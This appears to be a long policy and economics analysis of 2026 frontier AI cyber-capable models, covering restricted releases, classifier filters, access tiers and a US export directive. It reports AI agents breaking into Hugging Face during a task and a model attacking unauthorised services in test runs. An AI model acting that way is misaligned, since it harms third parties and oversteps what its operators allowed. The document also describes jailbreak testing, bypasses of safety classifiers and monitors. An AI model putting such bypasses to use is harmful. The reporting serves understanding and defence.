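| Margin forgone, compared with the quarter's operating profit | about a fifth | about four-fifths |

The 50% margin is also a rough estimate. A ChatGPT-written analysis of the prospectus, published by Hetzscholdt (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*, puts computing costs at less than half of second-quarter revenue. Those costs presumably include training as well as serving customers, so the margin on an extra sale would be higher than half. Mythos Preview probably cost more to run than Anthropic's other models, which would lower the margin.

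Later sales of Fable 5 offer a partial check on the 5% and 20%. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Claude Fable accounted for about 8% of business spending on all developers' AI models in September, as tracked by Ramp, a company that manages corporate expenses. Assuming Claude models together made up half of that spending, Fable brought in about 16% of Anthropic's sales to these businesses. Some of that money would have gone to Opus anyway, so the net addition was smaller. 潘 (2026), in *从“减速”到“加油”！Astra两周抢占13%份额，Anthropic考虑IPO前发布新模型应战*, reports that fewer businesses upgraded to Fable 5 than expected and that more chose the cheaper Opus 5. A 20% gain from general sale therefore looks high, but Fable 5 is an imperfect stand-in for Mythos Preview because it had filters and cost less than half as much.

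### Why fast growth does not make the restriction free

The 144% figure compares the second quarter with the first. Measuring what the restriction cost Anthropic would require comparing the actual second quarter with a hypothetical one in which it sold the model to everyone.

Much of the growth also came before the restriction. By early April, Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year, having risen 58% in March alone (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). That is $7.5 billion a quarter, so about two-fifths of the increase from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion was already in place when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Companies calculate these annual rates in different ways, so the fraction is approximate. Anthropic also had a new model to sell while it held Mythos back, having launched Opus 4.7 in April at the same price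 as Opus 4.6.

Similarly, the slowdown to 47% growth in the quarter after Fable 5 went on sale doesn't show that selling a Mythos-class model hurt the company.

### Customers lost, and a lead used up

About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, according to *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026). These customers can switch to another developer from one day to the next, though they can return just as quickly.

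Anthropic probably lost few customers for good during the 63 days, because it still led at the end of that period. Its own tests in June put Fable 5 ahead of rival models on nearly every benchmark. Some investors also told Reuters in September that they expected the lead to keep changing hands, and that large companies take a long time to replace a supplier.

The wait used up sales time that Anthropic could not recover, because a rival's next release largely determines when a model stops being the best, regardless of when its sales began. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 149 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Astra soon overtook Fable in the spending Ramp tracked. The restriction took up 63 of those 149 days, or 42%. Sales of a new model also take time to build, so a developer that starts late loses some of its best sales weeks at the end of the lead, rather than slow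 weeks at the start. The table may therefore understate the loss, although nobody could have known in April when Astra would arrive.

### When chips are scarce

These estimates all assume that Anthropic had spare chips to serve the new customers. It probably had few, since even in June it was unsure whether it could meet demand for Fable 5. It was also buying more computing capacity. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus records a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centres.

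If every chip is busy, each answer from Mythos Preview displaces answers from another model. Anthropic then loses only the difference between what the two models would earn on the same chips. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million returned, five times the price of Opus 4.8. If it also needed five times as much computing per token, an hour of chip time would have earned the same with either model, and selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have added no revenue. If it needed three times as much, an hour would have earned about two-thirds more with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.8.

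Anthropic had not announced the model's size in April, so outsiders cannot tell which case is more accurate. It could have rented extra chips instead of moving them from Opus, but it told investors that capacity bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. It attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to this higher cost. The chip shortage therefore lowers the estimate in either case, because Anthropic would have had to give up other sales or accept a lower margin on the new ones.

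### What the partners paid

Anthropic earned some money directly from the restricted release, but probably not much. It covered the first $100 million of its partners' usage with credits. That amount, at list prices, is less than 1% of second-quarter revenue, and the credits cost Anthropic less than that because it gave up only the computing capacity the partners used. If 50 partners each used $1 million worth a month, the credits would have lasted two months, and Anthropic would have earned almost nothing from the partners during the 63 days.

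Each of those 50 partners would have had to spend $8 million in nine weeks, after using up the credits, to replace even the lower estimate of $0.4 billion in forgone revenue. Only about 1,900 Anthropic customers spent more than $1 million in a year, so the high price could not make up for the small number of buyers.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later launched at $10 and $50 per million tokens, which Anthropic described as less than half the price of Mythos Preview. The price partners paid for Preview might have reflected the cost of running the model, or what a few rich companies would pay for something nobody else could buy. The lower price of the later models is consistent with either explanation.

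### Publicity, capital and government attention

The indirect gains may have been much larger. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Fortune that working closely with industry partners "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". These officers influence which AI products large companies allow, so their trust could help Anthropic sell its other models.

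Good publicity is also worth a lot to a company that is about to sell shares. Fortune put Anthropic's value at about $380 billion in April. In late May, while its best model was still off the market, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. If the attention around Mythos Preview made investors willing to pay just 1% more per share in that round, existing owners kept about $0.65 billion in shares that they would otherwise have given up. That is more than the lower estimate of Anthropic's lost revenue and over three times the lower estimate of its lost margin.

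The 1% is hypothetical, and very fast revenue growth gave investors another obvious reason to pay more. They may also have assumed that Anthropic would sell the model before long. But by this calculation, even a small effect on the share price would have covered the cost of the restriction.

Holding Mythos Preview back may also have spared Anthropic some losses. If selling it without adequate filters had carried a 1% chance of an incident that cut the company's $965 billion valuation by 8%, the expected loss would have been about $0.8 billion, equal to the higher estimate of forgone margin. For a company this valuable, a short delay can make financial sense even if it thinks a disaster is unlikely.

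Government attention is harder to count as a gain. Channelchek reports that the launch led to meetings between members of the Trump administration, technology executives and the heads of banks. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a national security risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Mythos Preview gave officials a reason to deal with Anthropic anyway, but in September a divided appeals panel still upheld the designation, according to Nolan. By June, Anthropic was also consulting the government about giving more customers access to Mythos 5, which made its sales depend more on official decisions.

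### Were capacity or marketing the real motive?

Richard Whaling, lead researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, told Fortune in April that he shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse, but thought the company probably lacked the chips to offer such a large model widely. If he was right, a chip shortage was at least part of the reason for a restriction that Anthropic presented as a precaution.

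The evidence that Anthropic was short of chips is good. A shortage would explain a high price, a waiting list or a limit on each customer's use, but not why Anthropic allowed its partners to use the model only for cybersecurity, or why it chose them by how much of the world depended on their software.

The restrictions on Opus 4.7 are even harder to explain by a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic had enough chips to sell that model to everyone in April, yet it blocked high-risk hacking requests and experimented with training methods meant to weaken the model's hacking skills. Security professionals had to apply for verification to get around the blocks. These measures saved little computing power and made the model less useful to some paying customers, so they make sense only if Anthropic was worried about misuse, or at least about being blamed for it.

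Capacity could still have influenced when the restriction ended. Anthropic might have spent those weeks making its models cheaper to run as well as building filters, and the June price cut would fit that. A shortage also made waiting easier, because Anthropic could not have served every customer willing to pay and so gave up less revenue.

The marketing explanation has a similar weakness. Publicity might explain why Anthropic announced the restriction so prominently, with some of the world's best-known companies as partners. But by then Anthropic could no longer keep the model secret, because Fortune had reported its existence in March after a data leak. If publicity had been the main purpose, Anthropic would have had little reason to keep blocking hacking requests after June, when it already had the attention and the filters were annoying customers.

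A company can benefit from a precaution it believes in, so evidence of a benefit does little to establish the motive. The outside tests of Mythos Preview's hacking ability are more useful, because they give Anthropic a reason to restrict the model regardless of any chip shortage or interest in publicity.

### Pressure from the stock market

On 1 June, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator. Eight days later it put Fable 5 on sale. The timing could suggest that Anthropic released the model to impress investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Dianne Na Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's research, told Fortune the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

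Anthropic wrote in June that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It released the model early and accepted that the filters would lose it some business. A company that cared only about growth before a share sale would have wanted narrower filters, but Anthropic also chose not to wait for better ones, as it could have done if safety were its only concern.

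Anthropic was under no immediate financial pressure to do so. Forgoing even $1.6 billion would have used up only about 1% of its cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The longer-term pressure came from its spending commitments, which had reached $895.4 billion by November. Only $70 billion of that was due within a year, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and Anthropic could pay that much from its existing funds.

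Anthropic warned those investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, where Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks out of roughly 300. Mowshowitz still thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did. This matches the policy it adopted in February, in which it dropped its promise to pause alone. An investor who read the prospectus this way could expect further delays like the one in April, but not a long halt while rivals caught up.

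### Who can make Anthropic sell

Ordinary shareholders have little formal power to force a release. The cover of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October describes two arrangements that limit it:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.
- A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

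Neither the trust's special shares nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits. The founders can hold a model back without other shareholders' approval, and the company's public-benefit status gives them a legal basis for doing so. The same arrangement lets them sell a model that other shareholders think is dangerous. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

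Investors can still pay less for the shares or refuse to buy them. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that public-benefit status could lead some to discount the stock. No obvious discount appeared when Anthropic went public in November. The company sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, when American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

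This does not rule out a discount, because nobody knows how investors would have valued an otherwise identical company without the public-benefit duty. Some investors had earlier expected a valuation close to $2 trillion, though slower growth could explain the difference. The November sale is also a poor test of whether investors tolerate a withheld model, because Anthropic was by then selling Mythos-class models to everyone. The May funding round is a better test because Mythos Preview was restricted at the time, and investors more than doubled the company's valuation.

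Investors' patience seems to have depended on Anthropic being ahead. After Astra's release in September, some told Reuters they were reconsidering Anthropic's position as the leading supplier of AI to businesses. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, reported that its users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

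On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on developers to improve their models more slowly. Within a week, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering countering Astra by releasing a new model before the share sale. One source said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly weighs a new model, outside safety auditors*, observed that Anthropic had to show investors that Claude was still competitive while also showing that the company was willing to move more slowly than it could. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, avoided part of this problem by ruling out a share sale in 2026, saying that concerns about AI safety made it a bad time for one.

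## June to December 2026: the withheld model sold to everyone behind filters

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June 2026, it still thought no developer had safeguards good enough to sell a Mythos-class model to everyone. It wrote that such safeguards had to be strong and precise, and called this "a major challenge". It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June.

Extra work explains some of this change. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. But Anthropic also accepted less than it wanted, launching filters it considered strong but not yet precise and promising to narrow them later.

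### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in the classifiers that run alongside the model. Fable 5 has the full set, while Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity classifiers switched off.

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 why a program crashes, and then asks for code that uses the crash to take over the machine. The first request looks like ordinary debugging, so the classifiers let Fable 5 answer. The cybersecurity classifier flags the second as a request for an exploit, and the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the programmer it has done so. Axios explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete such high-risk requests. The programmer may still get some help, but not the attack that Fable 5 could have written.

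In most of Anthropic's own applications this switch is automatic. Companies that use the API have to set up the fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Willison reported that Anthropic had planned not to tell users when it weakened answers about building advanced AI models, but apologised after an outcry and made those fallbacks visible too.

### The safety margin

In July, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests.

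| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended Fable 5 to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
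| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow |

No classifier can separate these categories perfectly, so Anthropic sets the filter to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the *safety margin*. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

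The margin also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks, since someone who fools the classifier slightly may only get an answer that was harmless anyway. More serious jailbreaks unlock one forbidden task or a whole class of them, so the number of jailbreaks people find is a poor guide to how well the filter works.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale from 0 to 4. It combines scores for four things:

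- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find out about it

The first score, for capability gain, depends on what other tools can already do. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021, would have scored high when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Anthropic uses a similar test to decide which searches for flaws Fable may perform, so Fable is allowed to do more as rival models improve. This makes sense for any single flaw, but it means that other developers' releases partly determine how much Anthropic withholds.

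### What the launch tests found

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the filters before the launch. It reported that its external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One outside partner tried single harmful requests, some of them combined with one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

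The institute's result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic's early biology prototype had withstood three times as many hours, yet a participant in a public challenge found a universal jailbreak of a more usable version within a week. Single requests are also an easy test, because a real attack takes many steps. Still, as of the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

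### Five thousand interruptions

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a fallback. At a rate of 5%, the filters would interrupt 50,000 of every million sessions. Anthropic has not said how many sessions are dangerous. If one in 100,000 were, a million sessions would include ten dangerous ones, and the filters would interrupt about 5,000 sessions for each of them, even if they caught all ten. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, the ratio would fall to 500.

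The filter could be worthwhile even at a ratio of 5,000 to one. If each interruption cost the customer $2 in lost time, 5,000 of them would cost $10,000. A successful attack on a hospital or bank could easily cost far more, so the filter could be worth using even if few dangerous sessions would have led to one. The case for it is weaker if attackers can get the same help from another model. Customers also bear the cost of the interruptions, and Anthropic may lose some of those customers, while most of the benefit goes to other people, who never learn that an attack failed.

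The 5% covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as hacking, and Anthropic blocked many of those requests on purpose. A day-long session with thirty interruptions also counts the same as a short one with a single interruption, so the figure may understate the trouble for people who give Fable long tasks.

### Complaints about the filters

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* predicted that Anthropic would reduce false positives but keep its aggressive overall approach. Fortune (2026) reported that even Andrej Karpathy, who had announced in May that he was joining Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". He hoped Anthropic could tune them over time.

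The filters first became stricter. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 because of US export controls, and when the model returned to sale on 1 July, it had a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

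The research firm Forrester was more concerned about control. Its *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) pointed out that customers depend on these safeguards but do not operate them. Anthropic decides what the filters cover and how sensitive they are, and customers cannot adjust them. Forrester also predicted that the first document most security teams would share about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts for bypassing the fallback.

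### What changed in September

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presented the release as a response to complaints about price, data retention and false positives. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

Anthropic made its classifiers more accurate and also forbade less. Fable 5.1 could now look for vulnerabilities, but requests for exploits, penetration testing and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs without their source code still went to an Opus model. The 60% reduction in interventions reflects both changes, so it does not measure how much more accurate the classifiers became. It also compares Fable 5.1 with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. If those included the stricter classifier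 from July, the reduction since the June launch was smaller.

The new rule fits the evidence about Mythos Preview, which had a much clearer lead in exploiting flaws than in finding them. It also favours defenders because maintainers have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the finished program. But security firms that examine other companies' products may not have the source code either, so the rule still blocks some of their work.

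Anthropic relaxed the filter while the model behind it became more dangerous. It said Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. After its own tests and attacks by outside testers, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Critical is the highest level on its draft scale, so this statement does not rule out a high-severity jailbreak. It is a weaker assurance than Anthropic gave in June, when it said testers had found no universal jailbreak.

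Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, comparing their scores also shows roughly how much the filters reduce performance for ordinary customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so the safeguards stopped Fable from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it otherwise could have. The original Fable 5 scored only 42.0%, well below the 52.3% of the cheaper Opus 5, so some customers had good reason not to pay extra for Fable.

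Anthropic also began charging 75% less for Fable to reread text it had already processed, which lowered the cost of a typical workload by about a quarter.

### Who keeps the data

At the June launch, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to Mythos-class models and their answers for 30 days. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests, and the stored records let Anthropic look for such attacks afterwards. Anthropic promised not to train models on the records, to log every time a person viewed them, and to delete them after the 30 days in almost all cases.

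Some businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Forrester warned that the new rule overrode these contracts and that customers could not opt out. A bank or law firm with such a contract therefore had to choose between its privacy terms and Anthropic's best model.

In September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's automated monitoring checks them there. The customer's own staff do any human review by default. Axios noted that OpenAI had recently previewed a very similar system, so Anthropic risked losing privacy-conscious customers if it offered nothing comparable.

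The arrangement protects confidential data, but it makes human review less independent. An employee may hesitate to report a colleague, and a company that is itself misusing the model has no reason to report anything.

Anthropic also exempted some customers from the 30-day data retention rule it had insisted on in June, although it had nothing ready to replace that safeguard. It planned to introduce Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from the autumn, and let eligible customers use Fable without any data retention until then. The new system was still unavailable when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and the exemption continued. The added risk is probably small, because the exempt customers are businesses that Anthropic can identify.

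### The Cyber Verification Program

A more accurate filter only partly helped security professionals, because their work often requires the capabilities that Anthropic wants to block. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program that relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved users. On 6 October it added Mythos 5.1 to the programme and introduced three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

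| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
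| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer during high demand | None |

Applicants for Red Team Access have to provide evidence of their work. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Every tier forbids extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data.

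Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier without asking them to reapply. It works with the US government to review other applicants for that tier. At any tier, it may turn away an organisation that mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, or one that a government could force to hand over its access.

In April, an independent researcher had almost no way to use Mythos Preview. Six months later, they could apply for a less filtered Mythos-class model if they had a paid subscription and provided an identity document and a description of their work. This answers much of the complaint that Anthropic had helped only large organisations. Anthropic's system is now similar to OpenAI's graduated access and has the same limits on what an identity check can reveal. Individuals still cannot apply for the tier that permits writing exploits.

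### The November models

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November and cut the price of both to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Vetted customers now paid about a third of what Mythos Preview had cost. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same starting price for Mythos as for Fable, so Anthropic charged no premium for the less filtered version.

Fable 5.2 passes flagged biology questions to Opus 5, but still passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 did in June. Newer Opus models are probably too good at hacking to be safe substitutes. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. As Fable improves and the fallback model stays the same, customers face a larger drop in capability when a cybersecurity request is flagged.

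That result also shows that more products now need the filters. Within months, Anthropic's cheaper models had gained hacking skills comparable to those of a model it gave only to vetted customers. Anthropic now also restricts these skills in Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and security professionals can apply for access through the same programme.

### Astra for everyone, its hacking skill for testers

OpenAI faced a similar decision in September with GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for hacking. OpenAI reported that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another test, on publicly known flaws, Astra also found and used two undisclosed flaws.

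The release on 3 September began with organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). General users could use Astra for defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but OpenAI blocked advanced tasks such as writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

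At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, the lower of two tiers it had created in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Blue gave approved defenders the GPT-5.6 Sol model without its system-level cyber filters. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, gave them a specialised model for testing exploits and more advanced research.

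OpenAI put more effort than before into training Astra itself to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Classifiers add further protection and are still needed, because the model alone failed to refuse 8.5% of the test requests.

OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking systems on its own. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. So OpenAI added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that appears unauthorised. It runs them whenever outside customers have Astra use tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

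These monitors can disrupt work more than Fable's fallback does. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may have to review an action before Astra continues. For API customers, the task stops. OpenAI warned that this could happen during long tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It also acknowledged that its restrictions would prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

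OpenAI issued these warnings on the day Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's looser filters. Yet Astra soon overtook Fable in the business spending that Ramp tracks. Strict limits on hacking evidently do not stop a strong model from selling, at least when most customers never need it to hack. Fable's weaker sales may have had more to do with its price, its data rules or its much broader block on biology.

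### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model went first to selected Daybreak Red customers, whose API requests must come from approved networks by default. OpenAI planned to give the model to every Daybreak Red customer over the following weeks. It also extended early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers.

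OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the systems a researcher has authorised. To test this, it gave the model a difficult task in an environment with other services that were easy to break into. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no such attacks. Vetting customers does not prevent these attacks, because an honest customer's model can still attack the wrong target.

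OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber was better than Astra at most hacking tasks, and early research with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. Irregular, a security company that tested both models, found them broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks. If Irregular is right, most of the dangerous capability is already in the model OpenAI sells to everyone, so the filters on Astra matter more than the restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber.

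Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders two months before it sold a filtered model to the public, whereas OpenAI sold Astra to the public within days, while many defenders waited two months for a version that would do their advanced work. OpenAI's approach loses fewer sales, but it gives defenders little head start, so it relies almost entirely on the filters to keep the same capability from attackers.

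### Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". The first users were trusted defenders, who received it without the cybersecurity safeguards (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

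These defenders got access through Google's Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the programme's members as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. The programme therefore gives some organisations a reason to buy Google's cloud services.

Google at first kept the whole model from the general public, as Anthropic had in April, but it announced its plans for wider release from the start. Kanchwala reports in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers would get access next, though Google gave no date for general release. Google was also less able to make customers wait. Anthropic believed it was months ahead of its rivals when it held back Mythos Preview, but businesses waiting for Argon in October could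 already buy Astra or Fable 5.1.

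## June and July 2026: the US government decides who may have access

For most of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decided who could use their models, but US officials made those decisions for about four weeks that summer.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for vetting new models. A developer could give the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom officials would help to choose. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

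A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days cover only the time before the first partners receive the model, so ordinary customers could wait longer. The administration used a compulsory power ten days after signing this voluntary scheme.

### The directive of 12 June

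Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

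The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Checking account holders might not have been enough, because many customers had built the models into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a foreign employee using such software could also count as receiving an export.

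The letter was what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export without first making a public rule. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. An export rule could therefore cover sharing the technology with a foreign engineer in California.

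The department cited two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. One lets it temporarily control new technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person worldwide.

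It is doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable customer receives the model's answers but not its parameters. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. But its own rules exclude the finished, machine-readable form of a program from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code.

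On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### What Amazon reported, and how serious it was

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had reason to take the report seriously because Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. In that version, as Rozenshtein recounts it, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety.

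Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that requiring every developer to recall models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because all developers' safeguards have similar narrow weaknesses.

The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

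Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and former head of security at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis.

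Officials published no evidence that the bypass could have unlocked much more than the researchers obtained, though the government's fear would make more sense if it could have. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the center tested Fable's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

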